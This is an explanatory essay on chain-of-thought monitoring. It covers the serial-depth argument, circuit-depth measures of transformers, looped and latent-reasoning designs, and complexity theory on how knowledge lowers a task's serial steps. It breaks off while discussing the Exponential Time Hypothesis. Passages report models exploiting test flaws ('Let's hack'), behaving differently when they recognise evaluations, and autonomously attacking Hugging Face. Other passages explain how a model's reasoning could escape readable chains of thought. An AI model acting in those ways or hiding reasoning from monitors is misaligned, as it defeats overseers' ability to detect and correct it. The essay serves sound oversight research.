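# Task hardness relative to the solver, and the compilation objection to serial-depth arguments

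## Why hard tasks are thought to force a model to reason in text

Chain-of-thought monitoring means overseeing AI systems by reading the text they write on the way to an answer. AI companies use it to catch models that cheat on tasks or take unauthorised actions. Part of the case for relying on it is the serial-depth argument, which holds that a language model's network can do only a limited amount of step-by-step work before the model has to write something down, so a task with enough steps should produce reasoning that people can read. The main objection is that the number of steps in a task depends on who is doing it, and a more knowledgeable system may do in a single step what today's models have to work out in text.

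### Layers, tokens and the way back down

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which are neural networks built as a stack of layers. Each token enters the bottom of the stack as a long list of numbers. Every layer does arithmetic on these lists, mixes in information from earlier tokens, and passes the results to the layer above. The model predicts the next token from the top layer's output. One run through the layers is called a forward pass and produces one token. Astral Codex Ten's plain-language explainer *The Specter Of Neuralese* puts a modern frontier model at around 100 layers.

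Some questions need more processing than 100 layers can provide. For these, the model can write down an intermediate result and start another forward pass with that result as part of its input. The text it writes this way before its answer is called its chain of thought. At first, people got models to produce chains of thought by asking for them in the prompt. Developers now train "reasoning models" to produce long ones, and Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, credits the technique with most of the advances in AI reasoning of the past two years.

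Writing matters because information moves only upward through a network's layers during a forward pass. Each layer reads only from the layer below it, at the current token or earlier ones. Suppose a 100-layer network works out at layer 80, while processing the tenth word of a problem, that some quantity is negative. When it processes the eleventh word, layers 81 and above can use that fact, but layer 20 cannot. If the next stage of the problem needs the kind of processing that happens at layer 20, the network can't get the fact there without writing it down. If the model writes the word "negative", that word enters at the bottom in the next forward pass, and all 100 layers can work on it. A longer prompt is no substitute, because the network processes the extra tokens in parallel, which leaves the longest chain of layers almost unchanged.

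Transformers therefore have a strict limit on serial steps, which are steps that cannot start until an earlier step has finished, but an enormous capacity for work that can be done in parallel. Adding up a thousand numbers takes few serial steps, because a network can add the numbers in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and finish in ten rounds. A treasure hunt takes many, because each clue gives the location of the next. A hundred helpers would hardly speed it up, since nobody knows where to find the fifth clue until somebody has read the fourth.

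### From limited depth to readable plans

The best-known statement of the safety argument is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025), a position paper by researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several research institutes. The paper starts from the architecture just described. Sophisticated planning needs working memory to store intermediate results for later use, and in a transformer any long enough chain of serial steps has to pass through the chain of thought at some point. This is the paper's firmest premise because it depends on how developers build the network rather than on what the network has learned to do.

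Korbak and colleagues' next premise is that a model needs this sort of planning to cause the worst harms, such as copying its own weights out of its developer's computers or sabotaging its developer's work while avoiding detection. When they wrote, they thought existing models were unlikely to manage a sophisticated cyberattack, but in July 2026 several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own. According to Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, the policy researcher Peter Wildeford noted that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could piece together what had happened. This serious incident left a readable trail, but it does not follow that the models had to leave one. Korbak and colleagues call it an open question whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning, and they expect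 the doubt to grow as people routinely trust AI systems with higher-stakes work, where a harmful act may take very little thought.

The argument also requires that people can understand the text. The architecture guarantees only that the tokens carry some information the model uses, so in principle a model could use ordinary words as a private code. Korbak and colleagues respond that models learn to write by predicting human text, which leaves them with a strong tendency to use words the way people do. They add that developers who train reasoning models mostly reward the final answer rather than the chain of thought, so the chain of thought can contain things that training would penalise in an answer. Models exploiting a flaw in a test have written things like "Let's hack" in their reasoning.

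Korbak and colleagues combine the first and last of these premises in what they call the externalized reasoning property. It holds that on sufficiently difficult tasks, transformers "must use chain of thought as a form of working memory", and that people can by default understand that chain of thought. The claim of necessity rests on the architecture, while the much weaker claim that people can understand the reasoning rests on current training methods.

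Korbak and colleagues also distinguish two reasons why a model might reason in text. One is necessity, when the model cannot do the task otherwise. The other is propensity, a tendency to write out reasoning that the model could have done silently. Propensity may account for much of the success of monitoring so far, though they say nobody knows how much. However, further training could remove this tendency, or a model might suppress it after learning that somebody reads its reasoning. Only necessity gives a reason to expect written reasoning from a model that would benefit from reasoning silently.

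The distinction also helps in interpreting research that seems to count against monitoring. Many experiments have found that a hint in the prompt changes a model's answer but the chain of thought never mentions the hint. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that people make too much of these results, because the experimenters tend to use tasks that the model could do without any chain of thought. On those tasks, the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

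### How difficult is "sufficiently difficult"?

Korbak and colleagues do not say where the threshold lies. A more exact version of their claim compares two quantities, one belonging mostly to the network and the other to the task. A model needs text on a task when

s(T, K) > d

T is the task, and K is the knowledge the solver brings to it, including skills and habits as well as facts. The serial requirement, s(T, K), is the fewest serial steps in which a solver with that knowledge can do the task. The opaque serial depth, d, is the longest chain of serial computation a system can do between points that people can read. The term comes from *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026), which formalizes the idea by representing a network as a circuit of simple operations and measuring the longest path through it.

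An example from Astral Codex Ten illustrates the inequality. Suppose that hatching an evil plot takes 1,000 layers' worth of serial processing and the model has 100 layers. Counting one layer as one step, s is 1,000 and d is 100. The model needs at least ten forward passes and has to write down its progress between them, which gives a monitor at least nine chances to notice something. If s were 90, the model could do the whole thing in a single pass, and the monitor would see only the result.

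The inequality is a sufficient condition for needing text but not a necessary one, because s counts the steps in the best procedure available and a real model may use a worse one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that practical systems are often highly inefficient compared with the theoretical optimum. A model may therefore fail without its chain of thought on a task that it could fit comfortably into one forward pass with a better procedure. This inefficiency helps anyone monitoring that model, but it makes the next model harder to predict. A failure to answer at once does not show that s exceeds d, since the model may just not have learned the shorter procedure yet.

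### The compilation objection

The objection is to the K in s(T, K). Compilation here means work done earlier, in training or practice, that lets a solver do a task later in fewer serial steps. For example, someone repeating last year's treasure hunt can walk straight to the prize. The clues are as cryptic as before and the person reads them no faster, but they have already done the serial work. The crudest case is a stored answer, but a better representation of the problem or a practised sense of which options deserve attention can also save steps.

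Applied to AI, the objection is that people call a task "hard" because current models fail at it unless they write out their reasoning. A more capable model will know more, so for that model s may have fallen below d, even if d has not changed. The reasoning for the task will then not appear in the chain of thought. If this happened to the planning behind a cyberattack, a monitor that had worked well on one generation of models could miss the same plan in the next.

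There is some reason to take the compilation objection seriously. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026), an OpenAI study, reports that models reason better without a chain of thought when their underlying network has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text more accurately. One would roughly expect a network that has learned more to predict better. But this doesn't show compilation, because a model with more knowledge may also have more layers, and either could improve its score without a chain of thought.

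This objection is separate from worries about new architectures, though public discussion in the autumn of 2026 often confused the two. OpenAI's Astra model reportedly uses a looped transformer, in which the data pass through some of the layers several times before the model writes a token. In Astral Codex Ten's example, a four-layer network that goes through its second and third layers three times does eight layers of processing. Looping therefore raises d. If the 100-layer plotter above could loop its whole stack three times per token, it would need three written handovers instead of nine, with no gain in knowledge. Pachocki has said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which would make the change modest. Other designs feed the network's internal numbers back in at the bottom without writing a token, so d grows with every round.

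Compilation does not change d. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, consider training that folds several steps of written reasoning into one forward pass, and conclude that it does not increase depth by their measure. The measure treats a network's weights as constants built into the circuit, so nothing a model learns adds depth. It is meant to track architecture and does that well. But a developer could report the same depth every year while its models did more and more tasks without a chain of thought. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that developers, other things being equal, prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for serial reasoning. This advice has the same gap, because it keeps d low but does not affect s.

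Even when a model needs to write out its reasoning, people may be unable to follow the text, or it may omit the part they care about. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a difficult medical diagnosis task. In cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without a chain of thought, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and the written reasoning almost never mentioned that influence. The paper's explanation is that a model may need text for one part of a task, such as converting laboratory values into familiar units, while another factor enters the answer in a single forward pass. This limit on monitoring is unrelated to s falling over time, but it shows that T in the inequality should measure only the incriminating part of the reasoning, which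 is what a monitor wants to see. That part has to exceed d by itself, however long the rest of the task is.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge, among the limitations of their proposal, that fewer tasks will have the externalized reasoning property as models become able to do more complex reasoning in their activations, the numbers that pass between layers. They do not say how fast they expect this to happen, or whether the main cause will be deeper networks or networks that store more knowledge.

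### Why behavioural tests cannot take its place

An argument about serial steps is useful because developers cannot rely on tests alone to learn how a model will behave. Models sometimes recognise a test and may behave differently when they do, so good behaviour in a test the model has recognised is weak evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki expects models to become more aware of being evaluated and current auditing methods to degrade. Developers also cannot write tests for abilities they have not thought of. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear as the company's models got better at predicting text.

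The serial-depth argument is meant to hold whether or not the model cooperates. If s exceeds d, the model cannot do the task without writing out its reasoning, whether or not it knows that someone is watching. Sheffield and colleagues show that a developer can work out d from the architecture and the training plan before training begins, but for most practical tasks nobody can work out s in advance. The usual way to find out whether a task needs written reasoning is to forbid an existing model to write and see whether it fails. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, a report on experiments of this kind, concludes that the need for text depends on the model as well as the task, so a safety case built on it covers only one model at a time. The argument is meant to go beyond behavioural tests, but it takes s from a behavioural test of a model that knows less than the one in question.

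## How much serial work fits between two written tokens

Counting layers gives a rough idea of how much a network can do before it writes something, but it is unclear what should count as a layer. Transformers contain rescaling steps that do very little arithmetic and attention steps that do a lot as they gather information from earlier tokens. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem by using circuit depth, a measure from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems require.

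### From layers to circuits

A circuit here is a diagram of a calculation. Numbers travel along wires into gates, and each gate does one simple operation and passes on the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow two kinds of gate. One combines two numbers, such as by adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger. The other applies a function to a single number, such as replacing it with zero if it is negative. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. Gates that run in parallel don't add to the depth, so it measures how long the calculation would take if every gate had its own processor.

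Many circuits can compute the same function, and the definition uses the shallowest:

Depth(f) = min over circuits C of (length of the longest path in C)

Here f is the function the network computes, S is the network's number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights), and C ranges over circuits that compute f with size polynomial in S. Polynomial size means that the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of S, which excludes absurdly large circuits.

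Opaque serial depth, d, is the greatest serial depth between one point in the calculation that people can read and the next. Somebody has to mark these points, and in an ordinary language model they are the tokens. Each written token restarts the count, so a model can write 10,000 tokens of reasoning without its d rising above that of a single forward pass.

### Counting the operations

Finding the shallowest circuit for a real network is probably intractable. But the depth of any circuit that computes the right function is an upper bound on the minimum depth, and the network's own code describes one such circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' algorithm starts at a readable output and traces backwards through the operations that feed it. At each operation, it takes the largest depth among the inputs and adds the operation's own depth. It stops tracing whenever it reaches another readable point.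 Since a gate can combine only two numbers, adding n numbers has depth log₂ n, rounded up.

Their worked example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and replaces a negative result with zero, for a depth of 2. Each unit in the second hidden layer multiplies its four inputs by weights at the same time (1), adds the products in two rounds (2), and replaces a negative result with zero (1), for a depth of 4. The output unit multiplies and adds in the same way but keeps negative results, for a depth of 3. The total depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

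Brown-Cohen and colleagues did the same by hand for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. In the table, T is the length of the text in tokens.

| Model | Layers | Upper bound on depth | Bound at maximum text length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

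The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Text length affects depth even less. In the 1B model, 22 of the 26 layers attend to at most 512 tokens, so longer texts don't add to their depth. The other four attend to the whole text, and each adds up T numbers twice, which gives the 8 log₂ T in the formula. Doubling the text therefore adds 8 to the depth. Going from one token to the maximum of 32,768 adds 120, or less than 3%.

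These figures count elementary operations, not steps of reasoning, so a depth of 4,490 does not mean that Gemma 3 1B can follow an argument with 4,490 steps. One of its ordinary layers has a depth of 169, much of which comes from adding up long lists of numbers, and a single inference that a person would recognise as a step may take several layers. The earlier example of a plot that needs 1,000 layers' worth of work counted each layer as one step, so comparing it with the figures in the table requires converting those layers into elementary operations.

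Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released software that does the count in seconds. It overestimates the hand-calculated bounds by around 28%, because it misses some ways of merging operations. They used it on a mixture-of-experts network, which has many alternative blocks in each layer and uses only a few of them for any one token. The network had 91 billion parameters but a depth of only 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B by the same software. They conclude that the design probably lowers depth, though the comparison isn't clean, because the mixture-of-experts network also had fewer layers (28 against 48) and handled much shorter texts. Still, the example shows that a developer can add an enormous number of parameters side by side, and so a lot of room for stored knowledge, with little effect on d.

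### Redwood's version of the measure

In the variant by Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research, a gate can be any function that turns two 32-bit values into one, so a single gate can multiply two numbers by fixed weights, add the products and replace a negative sum with zero. Two of Gemma's 16-bit numbers also fit into one 32-bit value, which saves a round in many of the long sums. With these and similar changes, Redwood puts the depth of Gemma 3 1B at 1,954 instead of 4,490. Depth figures for the same model can therefore differ widely, and they mean little without the counting rules used.

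For a standard transformer, Redwood gives an approximate formula:

depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ text length⌉ + 17)

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up, and width is how many numbers the network uses to represent each token. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, a width of 1,152 and a maximum text length of 32,768. The formula therefore gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, which is very close to the detailed count.

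By this measure, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Redwood would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. Depth in open models has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters they use per token. If developers keep increasing training compute fivefold each year, Redwood expects depth to grow by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. This is slower than almost everything else about AI, and it is the best evidence that d will not rise quickly while developers keep the present design.

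Redwood counts a point as readable only if the model learned the meanings of its tokens from human-readable material such as text or code. Developers may not add symbols without human meanings or train the model to store its internal numbers in existing ones. Ordinary later training does not affect the count, even if it turns the chain of thought into gibberish. Redwood accepted this so that a developer could determine the figure before training.

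The count can also be too high. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, every layer runs two long balancing routines on a small table of 16 numbers, which add 12,200 to the depth over 61 layers. The routines use nothing the model has learned, so they can't contribute to dangerous reasoning. Redwood calls this a flaw in its definition.

### Designs that raise the limit

Some designs let serial work continue without producing written tokens in between. The clearest case is latent reasoning, used in Meta's experimental COCONUT system, which feeds the network's internal numbers back into its first layer. Each step adds the depth of a whole forward pass. If a model as small as Gemma 3 1B reasoned this way for 1,000 steps, its serial depth by Redwood's count would be nearly two million, more than a hundred times that of the deepest open model that reasons in text.

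Looping multiplies depth by the number of loops, which may or may not be alarming. A 60-layer stack that runs twice is about as deep as an ordinary 120-layer stack. But even a doubling equals several years of growth in depth at the present rate, and a developer who has built a looped model can easily add more loops.

Recurrent networks, an older family, carry a running summary from each token to the next. Each update needs the previous one, so the longest serial path can run through all the layers and along the whole text. Depth therefore grows in proportion to the text's length, whereas in a transformer it grows only with the logarithm of that length. Some newer designs, such as Mamba, also pass a summary along when they run, but an equivalent calculation can do the same work largely in parallel. The definition of depth uses the shallowest equivalent circuit, so Redwood counts Mamba as only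 moderately deeper than a transformer.

A looped model can acquire the same kind of path by accident, through its cache. Transformers store some of the numbers computed for earlier tokens so that they can be used when processing later ones. Normally each layer reads only what the same layer stored, so information moves only upward. But suppose a model loops ten times per token and, to save memory, has only five cache slots, so that the sixth loop overwrites what the first loop stored. The next token's first loop can then read results from the previous token's sixth. By the next token's own sixth loop, the model has carried that work about five loops further, and it stores the result for the token after that. Over 1,000 tokens, a chain of reasoning could be about 5,000 loops long, even though no token gets more than ten. The model still has to write tokens to extend the chain, but they could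 be filler.

Memory that lasts between conversations could be worse. Brown-Cohen and colleagues find that no bound based on layers, width and text length applies if a model can repeatedly save internal numbers, read them back later and work on them.

### What is known about Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model's chains of thought are substantially less monitorable than those of earlier models. Most of the gap comes from shorter and less informative chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly so. Among longer chains of thought of similar length, the difference mostly disappeared, though it persisted in a few tests, including one on destructive actions. OpenAI also found that Astra can do far more tasks without reasoning in text than its predecessors can.

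The published evidence doesn't settle whether looping is responsible, though it could be, since a deeper network would need to write less. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture does not explain a different change, the sharp rise in Astra's ability to control what its chain of thought looks like when instructed to, but it doesn't say the same about monitorability. The November study by Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and others at the company found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, and that better text prediction does too, so both explanations remain possible.

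Outside the company, Redwood Research says the cause is unclear but considers the public evidence consistent with depth being a significant factor. Pachocki's statement that Astra is within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth does not rule this out. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and Redwood thinks OpenAI's more recent models may have been somewhat shallower. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors. Pachocki also did not specify in that statement how Astra's cache works, or whether the figure covers one token or a whole response.

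Looping may not be the only explanation for shorter chains of thought. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out that a model with more loops may need fewer written steps, but that making a model bigger would have the same effect. Kahn reports that Pachocki expects monitoring to get harder even without changes in architecture. If Astra has learned shorter procedures for tasks that earlier models had to write out, this compilation would shorten its chains of thought much as a deeper network would. Nobody outside OpenAI can currently tell how much each contributed.

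### The lookup-table problem

When depth is defined as a minimum over circuits, one of the circuits that counts is a giant lookup table. Any function has one, listing the correct output for every possible input, and looking up an entry takes few serial steps, however long it took to fill in the table. With n inputs, the lookup circuit has a depth of about n, but its size grows exponentially with n. This makes no difference for today's transformers, because n is usually much larger than the depth of the network itself. But if a model reasons through thousands of latent steps, the lookup circuit could be shallower than the model. The model would then count as doing little serial reasoning merely because somebody could in principle have written down all its answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider that unreasonable, and I think most people would agree that we learn nothing about how the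 model works from the existence of such a table.

They address this with the size limit in the definition, which excludes circuits that grow exponentially. Redwood instead sets a fixed limit of 10²⁶ gates, because "polynomial in S" is clearly defined only for a family of ever larger networks, not for a single one. Either limit excludes a table covering every possible prompt. With Gemma 3's vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, such a table would need about 10²⁷ entries for five-token prompts alone.

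Brown-Cohen and colleagues admit there may be other such cases they have not thought of. For practical decisions, they suggest it may be prudent to consider only circuits that experts judge "natural" or "reasonable". Redwood is less worried, because complexity theorists believe there is generally no good way to make a circuit shallower by modestly increasing its size.

The serial-depth argument is more vulnerable to errors in s than in d. An undiscovered shallow circuit for the network would only mean that the published bound on d is too high, which is a conservative error. An undiscovered shallow circuit for the task would mean that s is lower than people think, and a model might then do the task without writing anything. The size limit does little to rule this out. A table that imitates a network needs an entry for every input, but a table that solves the task needs entries only for the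 questions that come up, so it could fit easily within either limit.

Even an exact value of d would describe only the network. The bound for Gemma 3 27B is 11,662 whether the task is adding two numbers or planning a cyberattack. Determining whether it could do either without writing would also require s for each task, counted in the same elementary operations. An engineer can design a good circuit for addition and count the gates, but there is no such circuit for planning a cyberattack, and the number of steps would depend on what the planner already knew about the target.

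## Why hardness depends on what the solver already knows

Complexity theorists have sorted problems by difficulty for more than fifty years, but their results are not a direct substitute for testing a model to find s. In complexity theory, a problem is a family, an unlimited set of questions of one kind, and a result about it describes how the work grows as the questions get longer. Someone monitoring an AI system wants to know about an instance, which is a single question from the family, and about the particular system answering it.

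### Families and instances

3-SAT is a standard example of a family. Each instance is a list of rules about n on/off switches. A rule names up to three switches and a position for each, such as "4 off, 7 on or 9 on", and a setting of the switches obeys it if at least one of those switches is in its named position. The question is whether any setting obeys every rule. Calling 3-SAT hard means that for every algorithm that answers all instances correctly, the time it takes on some instances grows very fast with n.

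The definition needs both "every algorithm" and "all the instances". For a single list of rules for 100 switches, either the program "print yes" or the program "print no" gives the correct answer in one step. Perhaps nobody knows which one is right, but both are algorithms, so no single instance can be hard by this definition.

A solver who worked through the same list last week really does have the right one-line program in memory. Similarly, even if theorists proved that planning a cyberattack gets rapidly harder as computer networks grow, somebody who had already studied one company's network might still plan an attack on it quickly. The theorem also wouldn't show that most attacks are hard to plan, because results like this usually concern the worst cases. Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory's 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) says one of the field's basic questions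 is how often hard problems are hard, if truly hard problems exist at all.

### A puzzle that depends on the solver

In 1996 the cryptographers Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed a way to lock a message so that nobody could open it for, say, ten years. An attacker with a thousand computers could try a thousand keys to an ordinary code at once, so their time-lock puzzle requires work that seems impossible to divide among computers. The solver squares a number, divides the result by a fixed number (the modulus) and keeps the remainder, then repeats these steps on the remainder for a set number of rounds. Each squaring needs the result of the one before.

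In a small version, the solver starts from 2 and squares 1,000 times modulo 77. The first two results are 4 and 16. The next is 25, because 16² = 256 = 3 × 77 + 25, and the one after that is 9, because 25² = 625 = 8 × 77 + 9. A solver who knows only the rule has to do all 1,000 squarings in sequence.

A solver who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can do much better. Each squaring doubles the exponent, so the result after 1,000 squarings is

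2^(2^1000) mod 77

where "mod 77" means the remainder after division by 77. A theorem of Euler's implies that multiplying by 2 sixty times, which is (7 − 1) × (11 − 1), leads back to the same remainder. Only the exponent's own remainder after division by 60 therefore matters:

2^1000 mod 60 = 16, so the answer is 2^16 mod 77 = 65,536 mod 77 = 9

The whole calculation takes 13 squarings and a few doublings. Whoever sets the puzzle chooses the factors, and so needs only moments to prepare one that will take other people years to solve.

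Another solver might not know the factors but might notice the values repeating. The fifth squaring gives 81 mod 77, which is 4, the same value as the first squaring gave. From then on the values cycle through 4, 16, 25 and 9. Since 1,000 is a multiple of 4, the thousandth value equals the fourth, which is 9. The values repeat this soon because 77 is so small. With the 600-digit moduli of real puzzles, the cycle is almost always far too long for anyone to reach its end.

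| What the solver knows | Squarings needed | What else the knowledge answers |
|---|---|---|
| Only the rule | 1,000 | Any puzzle, slowly |
| 77 = 7 × 11 | 13 | Any puzzle with modulus 77 |
| Values from 2 repeat every four squarings | 0, after 5 to find the pattern | Any number of squarings from 2 |
| The answer is 9 | 0 | This puzzle only |

The task is the same in every row, but s ranges from 1,000 squarings to none, depending on what the solver already knows. Complexity theory has several ways to describe this knowledge.

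### How much a fast solver must have built in

Ko, Orponen and colleagues (1991), in *Instance Complexity*, proposed a measure of hardness for a single question. For an instance x of a family A and a time limit t,

ic^t(x : A) = the length of the shortest program that runs within time t, answers x correctly and gives no wrong answer on any other instance of A

The program may answer "don't know" on the other instances. The ban on wrong answers rules out "print yes", which would be wrong about many other lists of rules. The measure reverses s(T, K) by fixing the solver's time limit and measuring how much the solver must have built in to meet it.

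If somebody finds a fast algorithm for the whole family, that one short program covers every instance, and no instance is complex. If not, a solver can still store the answer to a single instance in a program like "if the question is this list of rules, answer yes; otherwise answer don't know". This program is about as long as the shortest description from which a computer can quickly rebuild the list. The length of that description is called the list's time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, and it sets an upper limit on the instance complexity. Other programs fall between these extremes and handle a special type of instance, such as lists whose rules mention only neighbouring switches.

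Ko, Orponen and their colleagues conjectured that for some instances, no fast program is much shorter than one that stores the instance with its answer. *The Instance Complexity Conjecture* (1995) states more exactly that any computable family without an efficient algorithm has infinitely many instances whose shortest fast program is about as long as the instance's own shortest description. Buhrman and Orponen (1996), in *Random Strings Make Hard Instances*, proved this for the hardest problems solvable in exponential time, and found that the number of such instances grows exponentially with their length. Lutz, Mhetre and Srinivasan, in *Hard Instances of Hard Problems*, showed that almost every instance of almost every exponential-time problem has close to the greatest possible instance complexity.

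However, Kummer (1994), in *Kolmogorov Complexity and Instance Complexity of Recursively Enumerable Sets*, showed that the conjecture fails if programs are allowed unlimited time. The paper constructs a family that no algorithm can solve completely, but in which each instance needs a special program only about as long as the logarithm of its description's length. So a little specialised knowledge can be enough to solve an instance even when no general method solves the whole family. This may be why the measure also appeals to people who study heuristics. *Formal Framework for Quantum Advantage* (2025), for example, defines a quantum version as part of a theory of heuristics that researchers find by trial and error.

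The theorems answer the compilation objection less fully than "greatest possible" suggests. They rule out a short trick that answers a hard instance along with many others, but they don't rule out a stored answer, and storing one takes little of a large model's capacity. A question of 3,000 characters takes at most 24,000 bits to write down at eight bits per character, while a network with 27 billion 16-bit weights holds 432 billion bits.

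### Advice and non-uniform circuits

Knowing the factors of 77 is more useful than knowing a single answer, because it helps with every puzzle that uses that modulus. Theorists model such general help as an advice string, which an algorithm receives along with its input. The advice may depend on the length of the input but not on the input itself, so the same string must work for every input of that length. The advice is usually also limited to polynomial length, which rules out a full list of answers, just as the size limit on circuits does.

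The same idea can be expressed with circuits. A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a family takes a series of circuits, one for each input length. The series is uniform if an efficient procedure can construct every circuit in it. A non-uniform series doesn't require such a procedure, so anything that helps can be wired in. P/poly is the class of problems that have non-uniform circuits of polynomial size or, equivalently, that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time with advice of polynomial length.

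Advice can let an algorithm solve a problem that no algorithm can solve alone. For example, no algorithm can decide, for every n, whether the nth computer program on some standard list ever stops. But if a string of n ones represents the question about program n, there is only one question of each length. One bit of advice for each length is then enough, because the algorithm can output that bit as its answer. The definition of advice doesn't require that there be any way to find out what the bit should be.

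*AI and the Power of Nonuniform Circuits* (2025), a post on the blog *Computational Complexity*, applies this to AI. The weights produced by a network's long training are the part of a non-uniform circuit that nobody has to construct when a question arrives. According to the post, theorists used to regard non-uniformity as a technicality that rarely helped in practice, until AI suggested that such circuits can do far more than anyone expected. A reader replied that models had so far solved only the kinds of problems people can solve, so the surprise might be how well training finds good circuits when they exist. That description of models is already out of date, but the point about training still matters. A model can use only the advice that training finds, and even if a short circuit for a task exists, no realistic amount of training may be enough to produce it.

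### Logical depth

Somebody has to produce the advice, and the physicist Charles Bennett's notion of logical depth helps to describe how much work that took. Bennett wanted to separate objects that contain the results of long calculations from objects that are merely random or merely regular. As Antunes, Souto and Vitanyi (2017) describe it, the logical depth of a string is the least time in which a b-incompressible program can produce it, which means a program that nobody could shorten by more than b bits. Information y that the solver already has enters the definition as a free input:

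depth_b(x | y) = the least running time of a program that produces x from y and that nobody with y could shorten by more than b bits

The condition on length excludes programs that simply store the result of a long calculation. A random string is shallow, because "print this string" is already about as short as a program for it can be. A string of a million zeros is also shallow, because a short program prints it quickly. A list of the answers to 1,000 time-lock puzzles with the same 600-digit modulus is deep if squaring has no shortcut. A program that stores the answers doesn't qualify, because it is much longer than one that contains the rule and does the squarings. The list is much shallower for someone who has the factors of the modulus, because a short program can use them to produce every answer quickly.

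Bennett proved a slow-growth law for this measure. According to *what increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012), a fast deterministic process cannot turn shallow objects into deep ones, and a fast process that uses chance can do so only with low probability. This fits the idea of compilation well, because if a model quickly produces something deep, some of that depth must already have been in its weights or its prompt. Months of training computation could have put it in the weights of a large model.

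However, the law is of little use for individual tasks because it constrains only long outputs. The answer 9 is shallow no matter how anyone found it, because "print 9" is about as short as a program can be, and a yes-or-no decision is shallower still. Logical depth also measures running time rather than the number of steps that must run in sequence, so it cannot determine s.

### Hardness nobody has proved

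Nobody has published a method that lets someone without the factors solve a real time-lock puzzle in substantially fewer serial steps, and nobody has proved that no such method exists. In 2020 the cryptographers Lior Rotem and Gil Segev proved that any method that speeds up the squaring using only arithmetic on the remainders, without looking at their digits, would also provide an efficient way to factor the modulus. This makes a shortcut less likely, but the theorem doesn't cover methods that use the digits, and nobody has proved that factoring is hard.

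People can do each squaring faster. In 1999 Rivest set a puzzle with about 80 trillion squarings and expected it to take 35 years. Bernard Fabrot, a programmer, finished it in 2019 after about three and a half years on an ordinary computer, but he still had to do all the squarings one after another.

For some families of problems, theorists can prove hardness for every algorithm. When chess is extended to larger boards, the time needed to work out who wins from a given position grows exponentially with any method, including those nobody has invented yet. Proofs like this are rare. The P versus NP question is whether many problems that look extremely difficult have an easy method that nobody has found. Most researchers suspect not, but Quanta Magazine quotes the complexity theorist Michael Sipser as saying that there is "no road map" to a proof. Theorists know even less about shallow circuits.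 *AI and the Power of Nonuniform Circuits* points out that they can't rule out that constant-depth circuits of polynomial size, with suitable advice, could solve a class of problems that almost everybody thinks is far harder than 3-SAT.

Proving that a problem is hard is difficult because the proof must cover methods that nobody has imagined. A recent article in *Frontiers of Computer Science* claimed to prove that P and NP differ, and that SAT, the general form of 3-SAT, requires something close to trying every setting of the variables. Allender and Williams (2025), in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, replied that the argument relies on an unwarranted assumption about all possible SAT algorithms.

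When nobody has proved that a problem is hard, people infer its hardness from the failure of many capable researchers to find a faster method. This is real evidence, and most modern cryptography depends on it. But it only reflects what people have managed to find so far, and somebody with different knowledge or abilities might find a faster method.

### The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

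That happened in October 2026 to one of the best-known hypotheses in the field. Trying every setting of n switches takes about 2^n steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, or ETH, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, holds that there is some constant δ > 0 for which 3-SAT always needs time of at least

2^(δn)

on the worst instances, whatever the algorithm. Researchers had found methods better than trying everything. Kovacs-Deak (2021), in *Algorithmic Lower Bounds*, lists one whose running time grows as 1.3303^n and another, which uses random choices, that grows as 1.308^n. These correspond to δ of about 0.41 and 0.39. Decades of work had made δ smaller, but nobody had found a way to push it all the way to zero, and most people took this as a sign that it couldn't be done.

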